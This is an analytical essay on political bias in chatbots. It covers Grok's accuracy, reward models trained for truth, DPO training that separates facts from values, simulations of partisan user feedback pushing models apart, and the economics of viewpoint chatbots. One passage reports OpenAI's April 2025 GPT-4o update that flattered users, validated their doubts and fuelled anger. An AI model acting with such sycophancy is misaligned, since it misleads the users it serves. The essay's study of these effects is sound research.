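BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the overall quality of the answers did not differ significantly between the five chatbots, but that Grok gave more "highly problematic" answers than expected, 29 of 50. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, because all five chatbots together gave only about 49 such answers. The 29 may include answers that the experts rated only somewhat problematic. The test also predates xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in mid-2025, so it doesn't measure whether those changes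 affected Grok's answers on vaccines.

An earlier study of conspiracy theories allows a more direct comparison because it tested Grok-2 Mini in two modes. FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology posed as a "casually curious" user and asked several chatbots about nine theories, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Grok's "Fun Mode" did worst. Its jokey personality has no obvious political side, so a change of tone alone can make a chatbot less careful about false claims.

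Political instructions changed at least one of Grok's answers to an empirical question. The Decoder reported that in mid-2025, Grok went from describing right-wing violence as deadlier to associating the left with more violent incidents. The two answers use different measures, since one side could commit more attacks while the other killed more people. A good answer would have given both numbers, with definitions and sources. A true-or-false test can miss the slant that comes from choosing whichever measure suits one side.

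Grok's record doesn't show that right-leaning models are generally wrong about science. On climate change, it conceded points to sceptics more readily than other models did, which is a different failing from denying climate change to everyone. The vaccine ratings are from early 2025, so testing the current version would be more useful than arguing further about the old one.

### Does training for truth push a model to the left?

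Political training may affect accuracy, but training a model to favor the truth could also influence its politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and nearly all of the models preferred left-leaning political statements overall.

One interpretation is that left-leaning positions fit the facts better, so a model that learns to score true statements higher will score left-leaning ones higher too. This could be right for statements that depend on a factual claim, such as one about the causes of climate change. It is less convincing for statements about how much the government should spend, which also depend on values. It also doesn't explain why the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

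Another interpretation is that the models had already learned to associate accurate writing with left-leaning writing. If the pretraining text contained many careful articles by progressive authors, training a model to favour careful statements could also increase its preference for progressive ones, even when the political statements were neither true nor false. But style seemed to explain the lean in only one of the team's four datasets, so this is at most part of the explanation.

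Researchers could test these interpretations by training one reward model on facts inconvenient for the left and another on facts inconvenient for the right, with the two sets of facts matched for style and difficulty. If both models became more left-leaning, the cause would probably be an association already present in the models. If the lean depended on which facts a model was trained on, the choice of facts would be the better explanation.

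Developers shouldn't assume that a model will stay as accurate when they move it to the right, and they should check whether correcting its facts has changed its politics. The experiment doesn't show that making a model more conservative makes it less truthful, because the researchers only trained for truth and measured politics.

### Errors that favour the left

Tests built around vaccines, climate change and the 2020 election are likely to find mostly right-wing errors, because the best-known falsehoods on these subjects come mainly from the right. A fair comparison also needs false claims that help the left. For example, researchers could ask both whether vaccines cause autism and whether nuclear power causes more deaths than coal per unit of electricity (it causes far fewer). FitzGerald and colleagues partly did this by including the false claim that Donald Trump had rigged an election.

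Some evidence already shows that left-leaning systems make errors. The left bot in He and colleagues' experiment failed to identify about a tenth of the true headlines and about a tenth of the false ones. It was more accurate than the right bot, but a liberal who trusted it completely would still have been wrong fairly often. Checking whether its wrong verdicts mostly helped Democrats would be a better test of political bias than measuring its overall error rate.

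Ordinary chatbots may also mislead by leaving things out. One answer in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, for example, opposed the death penalty without mentioning deterrence or victims' families, though every sentence in it could have been accurate. This resembles the CDC's selective use of the vaccine evidence, but the death penalty is partly a question of values, so a balanced response is appropriate, while the evidence on vaccines and autism points strongly one way.

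Critics of left-leaning chatbots should therefore separate factual errors from slant. If a chatbot gives a false crime figure, a correct figure from a reliable source is enough to prove the error. Critics can use the kinds of test described earlier to show slant, such as giving only progressive arguments on crime. Auditors will exaggerate the errors if they count every progressive answer as false, but they will miss the slant if they check only whether each sentence is true.

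The choice of fact-checkers raises a similar problem. He and colleagues took some of their true headlines and all of their false ones from fact-checking sites, which many conservatives distrust. An audit intended to convince people on both sides could have reviewers from each party agree on the answers before testing any model. If the reviewers can't agree on what the evidence shows for a question, it should go into a separate set.

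### Training facts and values separately

A developer can reduce the risk of teaching a model false claims by separating facts from values in the training examples. For a question about compulsory vaccination, the left- and right-leaning answers could start with the same accurate passage on safety and effectiveness. The left-leaning answer could then emphasise protecting other people, while the right-leaning answer could emphasise parental choice.

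This works particularly neatly with DPO. Let f be the shared factual passage, v₊ the preferred political argument and v₋ the rejected one. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of f multiplied by the probability of the argument that follows it. Since both answers begin with f, its terms cancel, and the margin in the DPO loss becomes:

$$m = \ln\frac{\pi(v_+ \mid x,f)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v_+ \mid x,f)} - \ln\frac{\pi(v_- \mid x,f)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v_- \mid x,f)}$$

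The pair therefore trains the model on the argument but does not directly train it on the facts. By contrast, the PoliTune pair that ranked Breitbart above cross-checking several outlets trained the model to change its sources as well as its politics.

The cancellation doesn't guarantee that the model's factual claims will stay the same. The same internal numbers help produce both the political viewpoint and the factual claims, and Chen and colleagues found that political training on one topic can spread to others, including science. A developer could therefore add a second set of pairs in which both answers take the same political side but only one is accurate. For example, both answers might oppose compulsory vaccination, one by appealing to parental choice and the other by falsely claiming that vaccines cause autism. Marking the first as preferred would teach the model to argue for its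 side without the false claim.

Tests should also separate questions about vaccine safety from questions about vaccine policy. Researchers could put both kinds of question to the four copies proposed earlier (left-trained, right-trained, non-politically trained and unchanged). The left-trained and right-trained copies should disagree about whether the state may require vaccination, but all four should give the same answer about whether vaccines cause autism. The test should include sceptical users and several turns of conversation, with web search both on and off, because a model that answers correctly at first may change its answer when a user pushes back or a search returns a misleading page.

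A small drop in accuracy is easy to miss. If the unchanged copy answers 95 percent of factual questions correctly and the political copy answers 90 percent, researchers would need about 430 different questions for each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Giving both copies the same questions and comparing their answers one by one could reduce that number. Ten questions about vaccines would be enough to expose a chatbot like Neo-LLM, but not to detect a slight loss of accuracy in an otherwise accurate model.

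Rozado, Chen and colleagues, and the PoliTune team measured how far training moved their models politically, not whether it changed the accuracy of their answers about vaccines. Another team, He and colleagues, came closer by comparing the accuracy of two political versions of one model, but they created the versions with instructions and sources instead of retraining, and tested them on political headlines instead of vaccine questions. Researchers could fill this gap by retraining PoliTune's models and asking them the same vaccine questions before and after. This would take little computing power, because the models are small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

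## Could models drift apart politically without anyone intending it?

Gab and xAI set out to change their chatbots' politics. But models could also drift apart because of who uses them, even if every company wanted its model to be neutral. Suppose Democrats slightly prefer one chatbot and Republicans another, and each company trains its model on its own users' ratings. Progressive answers get higher ratings on the first chatbot and conservative answers on the second, so the models' answers begin to differ. People notice, more of them choose a chatbot by its politics, and the ratings become more one-sided. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

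The spiral depends on three conditions. People's politics must affect which model they choose. Feedback from a partisan audience must change a model lastingly, including on questions that users didn't rate. People must then notice the resulting differences and let them guide later choices. Experiments support the first two conditions, but nobody has tested the third directly.

### Do people choose models by politics?

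The main evidence on how people choose AI systems comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Törnberg and colleagues summarise the experiment, and several of the same researchers describe it in a companion working paper. Participants rated answers from four AI systems, then chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

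The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accurate answers, so payment didn't remove it. The gap may have widened because participants had seen more answers by then, or because they expected a model that shared their politics to be more accurate.

Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had picked at random. The persistence values in the paper correspond to about 65 percent when models had neutral labels and 77 percent when they had names. Brand names therefore seem to add some loyalty, but most of it remains without them.

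Törnberg and colleagues don't report the gap between the parties separately for named and unnamed models, although it matters a great deal for the spiral. If a Democrat avoids Grok because she dislikes Elon Musk, a change in Grok's answers would have little effect on her choice.

People also sort themselves between chatbots by party outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two bots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 percent of the posts that both checked, so the choice of bot already affects what people read about a claim. But both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones,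 so neither bot's verdicts simply followed its users' politics.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

### What a partisan audience teaches a model

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether an audience can change a model's politics. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and a second copy on feedback from an audience with the reverse split. They repeated this with three open models, using DPO.

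The users were simulated from Pew survey data. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions that divided the parties, and each answer picked one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then contributed one preference pair each. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion.

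The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. The table shows how often the copies chose different answers. The weaker training used one pass through the data instead of two, and each step changed the model a third as much.

| Model | Different answers, stronger training | Different answers, weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
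| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

The stronger-training figures are averages of five runs. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs for a given model would come out this way about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

But many of the differences had little to do with party. The team gave each answer a political margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans. An answer chosen by 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans has a margin of 0.20. The figures the team later used in its simulation imply that stronger training moved the two copies' average margins only 0.024 to 0.045 apart. The disagreements largely cancelled out or involved answers about equally popular with both parties.

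#### Topics outside the training data

In a harder test, the team removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions and tested the copies only on that subject. The Qwen copies still differed on 39.8 percent of questions, or 33.7 percent with a different prompt format. They kept about two-thirds of their partisan difference with one format and more than four-fifths with the other.

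The larger models were less consistent. Mistral's partisan difference carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, while GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed in no clear political direction. Some tests were also small, with only eight questions on foreign policy. Chen and colleagues had already found that one-sided training on a single topic can affect a model's answers on other topics, so the result for Qwen isn't surprising. The results for Mistral and GPT-OSS suggest that how much the effect spreads depends on the model.

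#### How strong was the feedback?

A 90–10 audience is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, and the simulated users made the feedback more extreme because each one sided with their party's majority. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favour a policy. If real people gave the feedback, 58 percent of the mostly Democratic audience and 42 percent of the mostly Republican one would prefer the answer in favour, a difference of 16 points. With the simulated users, the figures become 90 and 10 percent, a difference of 80 points.

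An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, helps show what milder sorting would do. The team gradually replaced each copy's own feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population. The middle column of the table gives the party split that would produce the same difference between the two audiences.

| Feedback from the shared pool | Equivalent audience split | Questions answered differently |
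|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90–10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80–20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70–30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60–40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50–50 | 3.8% |

If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans were divided between two models, the 10.3-point gap in the companion experiment would split each model's audience about 55–45, and the 19.9-point gap would split it about 60–40. With that much sorting, copies of this small model would therefore differ on roughly a tenth of the questions or fewer, even with the exaggerated feedback.

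The main experiment had no pair of copies trained on the same audience, so some of the differences it found could be random variation between training runs. The last row helps address this. Copies that learned from the same population differed on only 3.8 percent of questions, so chance probably explains little of the 31.9 percent. But the team ran each condition only once, with one very small model.

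More feedback also increased the share of answers that differed, from 20.6 percent with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9 percent with 50, although the questions and the audiences' politics stayed the same. A model can therefore keep shifting even if its audience doesn't become more extreme.

### Do companies train on their users' reactions?

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. They combined its scores with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the heart score a small weight increased heart reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent.

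The larger weight also made the chatbot less helpful by the team's own measure. Its tone became "more positive and bubbly", and too much training of this kind produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" So users' reactions can change a real chatbot in ways nobody planned.

It is less clear whether they would change its politics. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If a conservative audience mostly rewards warm birthday messages, training on its hearts would do little to make a model more conservative. The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. A chatbot trained this way might become less willing to decline political questions, but Han and colleagues didn't test that.

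OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company believes that several changes, including the new ratings, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the model because automated tests looked good and trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was off. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

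OpenAI's mistake made the model agree more with everyone rather than moving it towards one party. Partisan drift would be harder to catch because a company's users might be content with it.

### Simulating the spiral

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds, because no single experiment can show what happens when people repeatedly choose models and models repeatedly learn from them. Each user and model has a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Half the users come from a left-leaning group centred on −0.4 and half from a right-leaning group centred on +0.4. The models start close to zero, with small random differences.

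In each round, every user picks a model. If user i is at position xᵢ and model m is at position zₘ, the probability of choosing that model is:

$$P_{im} = \frac{e^{-\alpha |x_i - z_m|}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha |x_i - z_k|}}$$

Here α measures how much people care about political fit. When α is zero, they choose a model at random, and as it rises, they increasingly favour the model whose politics are closest to their own.

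#### From a choice gap to a sensitivity

The team estimated α from the companion experiment by simplifying the choice to two models. Take a Democrat at −0.4 and a Republican at +0.4, with one model at −0.1 and the other at +0.1. Each person is 0.3 from the closer model and 0.5 from the other. The paper writes this difference of 0.2 as 2d, so its "perceived distance" d is 0.10. The formula then gives the gap g between the two parties' chances of choosing a given model:

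$$g = \tanh(\alpha d), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\operatorname{atanh}(g)}{d}$$

The function tanh barely changes small numbers. For the 10.3-point gap, atanh(0.103) is about 0.1034, and dividing by 0.10 gives an α of 1.03. As a check, this α gives the Democrat a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−0.206)), or about 55 percent, of choosing the left model, and the Republican a chance of about 45 percent.

The weakest part of this estimate is d, the difference people saw between the models, because nobody measured it. If people saw only half as much difference as assumed, they must have cared twice as much about it to produce the same gap, and α would be 2.07. For the 19.9-point gap, α is 2.02 with the assumed d and 4.03 with half of it. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from mild to strong sensitivity.

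#### When differences grow and when they fade

After people have chosen, each model moves towards the average feedback of its own users, written f̄ₘ:

$$z_m^{\text{new}} = z_m + \eta(\bar{f}_m - z_m) - \lambda z_m$$

η sets how quickly a model learns from its users, and λ sets how strongly regularisation pulls it back towards a neutral baseline. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. In one round, a model at −0.10 whose users average −0.32 would move by 0.05 × (−0.22) + 0.01 × 0.10, or −0.01.

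With α at 4.0, the initial differences grew and the audiences separated. The models mostly kept their original order, with a correlation of 0.974 between starting and final positions, so small accidents at the start largely decided which side each model ended up on. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the differences almost disappeared.

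The formulas also imply a rough rule for when the spiral starts. Users are on average about 0.41 from the centre. While the models are still close together, one that is slightly to the right of the others, by a distance δ, attracts users who average about 0.41αδ to the right. The differences between models grow if this pull is stronger than the pull back:

$$0.41\,\alpha > 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\eta}$$

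With the main simulation's settings, α has to exceed about 2.9 for the initial differences to grow. Of the four values from the companion experiment, only 4.03 is that high. At the other three (1.03, 2.02 and 2.07), the differences would fade. Even with no regularisation, the threshold would be about 2.4, still above those three values. So the growth in the main simulation depends on an α near the top of the plausible range.

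Törnberg and colleagues found that users' tendency to return to the same model could make political differences between models grow in borderline cases where they would otherwise fade. In the companion experiment, 71 percent of people did return to the same model. The wider set of simulations also produced both outcomes, and the researchers don't claim that fragmentation is inevitable. The simulation's rounds don't correspond to months or product releases, so it can't show how fast models would drift apart.

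### Would real users push models apart?

The simulation assumes that people reward answers close to their own politics, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party. If users rate answers this way, Democratic and Republican audiences would both push their models towards the centre. However, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* points to research in which people preferred personalised chatbots that shared their views, although these left them less informed. Both findings could be true if people prefer balance when comparing two answers side by side but prefer agreement in a long conversation. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans in ordinary chats would be the most useful evidence, but only the companies have them.

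We also don't know whether people would notice the differences that feedback produces. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people saw bots built for the other side as politically more distant than bots built for their own, but the two groups' answers overlapped a lot. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the opposing bot would report the greater distance about 64 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Those bots had partisan sources and instructions, and a shift of a few hundredths in political margin would be much harder to detect. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which.

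Models could still drift apart if nobody noticed, because loyalty alone can keep audiences separate. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) analyse a market in which people either use the platform they habitually prefer or switch to whichever one predicts best for them. They prove that when habit decides at least half the time, a model can end up serving its own users well and everyone else arbitrarily badly, because it can't learn about people who never use it. This can happen even when some other model would serve the whole population well.

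Drift caused only by loyalty has a limit. In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, a fixed audience split 60–40 would average 0.08 from the centre, and its model would settle at about 0.07. The drift reinforces itself only if people respond to the widening gap by sorting themselves further.

Real chatbots show little sign of a spiral so far. When Brookings tested seven in late 2025, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted, and xAI had changed Grok's instructions on purpose. Grok attracts more Republicans, so user feedback could have contributed to the shift on abortion that Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Deliberate training could also have contributed, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

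### Keeping models together

The most direct remedy is to pool feedback so that every model learns from the same population, whoever its own users are. In the small Qwen experiment, this removed most of the difference between the copies, and the first quarter of shared feedback achieved more than a third of the reduction.

A company that runs several models can pool their feedback fairly easily, but if its customers are mostly conservative, most of the pooled feedback will come from conservatives. The company could correct for this by giving some ratings more weight. If its users were 60 percent Republican and 40 percent Democratic, it could give the two parties equal weight by counting each Republican's rating as 0.83 and each Democrat's as 1.25. But it would need to know or guess its users' politics, which many people would reasonably object to.

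Pooling feedback across companies is harder because the feedback is commercially valuable and each company wants to please its existing customers. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, none of which would require companies to exchange raw user data. Narang and colleagues propose that a model also learn from competitors' answers, and they prove that this can restore good performance for the whole population if the competitors are good enough. On political questions, though, copying the majority would bring models together left of centre, because most leading chatbots lean left in American tests.

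Stronger regularisation has the same limitation. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the differences in the simulation, where the baseline is exactly neutral, but a real developer would be keeping the model close to an earlier version that may already have a political lean. Another sensible safeguard, also recommended by Törnberg and colleagues, is to train test copies on feedback from audiences with different makeups before a release and check whether their answers diverge.

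If feedback is pooled, a single model could also learn to answer users differently depending on their party. When the team trained models on balanced feedback that named each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 percent of questions, while the small Qwen model did so on only 3 to 4 percent. The team trained each model only once, so the difference between the two models is only suggestive. The Algorithms+Elections Project found a slight shift of this kind in ChatGPT's answers when its memory was on.

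#### Whose preferences count?

Someone has to decide who belongs in the pool. A pool of all ChatGPT users would include people in many countries, whose views on guns or healthcare may be far from those of most Americans. A pool of all ratings would favour people who rate often. A representative sample of American adults would avoid both problems, but its majority could outvote a religious or ethnic minority on questions that mainly affect that minority. Törnberg and colleagues argue that such decisions need independent oversight and public participation, and shouldn't depend on which users click most.

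A representative pool wouldn't necessarily make a model neutral either. Suppose the pool splits evenly over abolishing the electoral college, so half the preference pairs favour each side. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin is zero, which leaves the model where it started. A model that recommended abolition by default before training would probably still do so afterwards.

Some separation between models may also be good for users. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) proves that when people move to the services that work best for them and services retrain on their current users, every stable outcome assigns each group to a single service. It also finds that several services lead to better outcomes than one that tries to fit everybody. This is a reasonable argument for letting models differ on questions of value, but not on factual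 questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, where neither a partisan audience nor a national one should determine the answer.

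## Is there a market for models with different viewpoints?

A company can cheaply make a model with a particular political viewpoint, but keeping it online for the public costs much more. Small companies also often depend on a supplier that can cut them off. It is unclear how many people want such a model. People rate neutral answers highly, yet many pick the chatbot closer to their own side when they have to choose. The US government has also become an important customer, with its own rules about political neutrality.

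### The cost of making a model and the cost of running it

Rozado spent less than $300 to make RightWingGPT, but he did not open it to the public. A contributor to the forum Scanalyst explained that Rozado couldn't afford the hosting and had invited researchers to contact him for access. OpenAI ran the underlying model on its own computers and charged for each use, so Rozado's bill would have grown with every conversation.

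Later in 2023, developer Ross Lazerowitz paid $83.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his workplace chat messages, as Willison reported in *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (2023). The messages totaled 10.4 million tokens, or $8 per million. At that rate, one pass through the training sets of LeftWingGPT and the second RightWingGPT would have cost about $115. Rozado's total of about $2,000 probably reflects repeated passes and trials. When Lazerowitz asked his model for a blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning," which shows that a cheap training run can produce a model that imitates chat messages instead of doing the task.

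Developers who rent their own hardware can now pay even less. Cortez, in *Building FinOptix-14B*, describes training a model with 14 billion parameters to advise companies on their cloud-computing bills. The training run cost $4.08, though he says the whole project cost more. *Fine-Tuning an AI*, by zwischenzugs, describes training a small model to write emails in a personal style for about $1 per run. Neither model is political, but the price of a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, so training on a few thousand political examples should cost about as much as training on a few thousand of any other kind. Writing good examples and checking the results will usually cost more than the computing, especially if a company wants members of the public to rate the answers.

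A company that offers a model to the public needs a graphics processor available at all hours. The table shows what renting one processor for 30 days would cost at some advertised hourly prices. The first three prices come from *How to Train Your AI Model for Under $1/Hour* (2026), a post by the rental marketplace Clore.ai, which has an interest in making its larger competitors look expensive. The last comes from Nevrai, a developer's blog.

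| Processor and provider | Price per hour | Price for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Amazon | $4.50 | $3,240 |
| A100, Google | $2.95 | $2,124 |
| RTX 4090, Clore.ai | $0.07–0.12 | $50–86 |
| RTX 3090, RunPod | $0.22 | $158 |

Renting even the cheapest of these for a month costs more than Cortez's training run did. A company charging $10 a month would need 324 subscribers to cover the rent on one H100. Any of the four processors has enough memory for a model the size of PoliTune's. But a popular chatbot would need many processors to answer everyone at busy times, and the largest models don't fit on a single one.

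A student writing on DEV Community ran into this problem on a small scale. The student had used low-rank adaptation, the method behind PoliTune, and the correction was only 16 megabytes. The free hosting service couldn't load it separately, so the student merged it into the original model. The merged file was 14 gigabytes, and the free service couldn't run that either. Such a correction is cheap to train and store, but someone still has to run the whole model each time a user asks a question.

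Some companies avoid hosting a model themselves. They can let people download the model and run it at home, as Mike Adams did with Neo-LLM, but it then has to be small enough for home computers. Someone who wants help with tax forms and computer code as well as politics may find such a model much worse than the free version of ChatGPT. Companies can instead write political instructions for a large company's model and pay for each use. This gives customers a better model but leaves the company dependent on its supplier.

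### When the supplier can say no

In 2023, the browser company Tusk launched GIPPR, a conservative chatbot named after Ronald Reagan's nickname that ran on OpenAI's technology. Tusk shut it down a month later. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, Tusk said OpenAI had accused it of breaking rules on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". Tusk's chief executive thought the real reason was that GIPPR didn't share what he called ChatGPT's "leftist agenda". OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared, so Tusk is the only source for the claim that OpenAI cut GIPPR off and for the reason.

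OpenAI did confirm a similar decision in January 2024. A group supporting Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for president, had hired the start-up Delphi to build a bot that talked to voters in his voice. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that OpenAI removed Delphi's account because OpenAI's policies prohibited political campaigning and impersonation. Delphi then rebuilt the bot with open-source models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*.

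Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign found another way around OpenAI's ban by running a chatbot through Microsoft. The bot disappeared but was back online by early March 2024, according to news items collected in OECD's *RFK Jr. Campaign's AI Chatbot Spreads Misinformation, Circumvents OpenAI Ban* (2024).

The Phillips and Kennedy bots belonged to election campaigns, so they don't show whether OpenAI would cut off a conservative or progressive chatbot that had no candidate behind it. It might not, since its 2025 Model Spec allows a developer to instruct a model to argue against affirmative action. But a company whose only product runs on someone else's model faces the risk that the rules for using that model could change.

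Truth Social depends on Perplexity in the same way. If Perplexity raised its prices or ended the arrangement, Truth Social would have to pay more or rebuild Truth Search. Perplexity could also switch to a different underlying model, which might move the answers to the left or right even if the list of conservative outlets stayed the same. xAI doesn't depend on a supplier in this way because it trains its own models, but very few companies can afford to do that. For most others, the safest choice is an open model, which nobody can take back after they have downloaded it, though they then have to pay for their own hosting.

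### Do people want a chatbot on their side?

Experimental evidence on demand seems to conflict. In the rating study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people preferred neutral answers. In other experiments, people's politics influenced which fact-checking bot or brand they chose.

Part of the explanation is that the experiment by He and colleagues offered people only two fact-checking bots, one from each side. Anyone who would have preferred a neutral bot had to choose whichever seemed closer. The experiment therefore shows which side people prefer when they must pick one, but it provides little evidence about whether they would turn down a neutral bot.

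People also choose a chatbot before they have read its answers, so they rely on its reputation. A Republican who wants balance might choose Grok because Musk advertises it as neutral. If she then rated unlabelled answers, she might give the highest marks to one from Google. Her choices would be consistent, because she wanted balance both times and had better information the second time.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro explained in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) how a source can gain trust by agreeing with its audience, even if the audience cares only about accuracy. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that crime is rising. She thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be good, in which case it gets such things right 90 percent of the time, or poor, in which case it gets them right 60 percent of the time. If the paper reports that crime is falling, the chance that it is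 good drops from 50 to 37 percent in her eyes:

$$\frac{0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.1)}{[0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.1)]+[0.2(0.6)+0.8(0.4)]} \approx 0.37$$

If a newspaper reports that crime is rising, as a reader expects, her estimate of the chance that the paper is reliable goes up to 57 percent. A paper that wants her trust therefore has a reason to tell her what she expects. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this incentive weakens when readers can later find out whether a report was right. Users will find out within days if a chatbot predicts the wrong election winner, but no later event will show them that it gave a one-sided answer on the death penalty.

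The rating study compares averages, so it also doesn't rule out a small but valuable market for chatbots with a political viewpoint. If 80 percent of people preferred a neutral chatbot, 10 percent a progressive one and 10 percent a conservative one, neutral answers would get the highest average rating. But 10 percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, plenty for a company the size of Gab.

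A more useful experiment would give people clearly labelled neutral, progressive and conservative chatbots and let them switch between the three for several weeks. Some of the chatbots should also cost a few dollars. People can easily say they would consider using a chatbot, but a company needs to know whether they will pay for it.

#### What people actually use

The best-known brands dominate the chatbot market. In February 2026, 44 percent of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 17 for Copilot, 14 for Meta AI, 8 for Grok, 6 for Claude and 3 for Character.ai, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). These shares add up to 116 percent, so many people use more than one chatbot. A viewpoint model could therefore find customers as a second chatbot for political questions, without replacing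 ChatGPT.

Grok's 8 percent is the only large figure for a chatbot whose maker promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. It doesn't measure demand for conservative answers, because Musk's social network X puts Grok in front of its users, who may want it to explain a post, make a picture or write code. In 2025, xAI also sold businesses the "Unprompted" version without Grok's political instructions, so at least some of its income came from a product closer to the political mainstream. Pew's list leaves out Arya and Truth Search, and little public evidence shows how many people use them or how much money they make.

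A company's reputation with each party can also have little to do with its chatbot's politics. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Yet people in the rating study saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted to the left. If Republicans chose chatbots mainly by slant, OpenAI should have been losing their goodwill. Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

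Some party differences in AI use that look like political taste are due to the jobs people have. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans often used AI at work in early 2026. Once they accounted for education, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and once they added occupation and industry, it reversed. A chatbot that sells well to universities and software companies would have many Democratic users even if none of them cared about its politics. In many workplaces, the employer chooses the chatbot.

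### Lessons from partisan newspapers

Economists have studied a similar market for much longer. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers dislike slant but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Let d be the facts, s the slant that a newspaper adds and b the reader's belief, all on one scale. Leaving aside the price of the paper, the reader's dissatisfaction is:

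$$\chi s^2 + \varphi (d + s - b)^2$$

Here χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ how much she dislikes contradiction. The slant that displeases her least is:

$$s^* = \frac{\varphi}{\chi + \varphi}(b - d)$$

Suppose the facts are at 0 and the reader's belief is at 1. If she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, the newspaper's best slant is 0.5, halfway between the facts and her belief. If she dislikes slant four times as much as contradiction, the best slant is 0.2. It is zero only if she doesn't mind contradiction or already believes the truth.

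In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of the news market, competition doesn't remove slant. When readers share a belief, rival newspapers all slant towards it, and competition only lowers their prices. When readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market and move further apart than their readers are, because two similar newspapers would have to undercut each other on price. Someone who reads both can still piece together an unbiased account.

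American newspapers behave partly as this theory predicts. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how closely the wording of daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. They found that readers clearly preferred like-minded news and that papers responded to this preference. Readers' preferences explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less.

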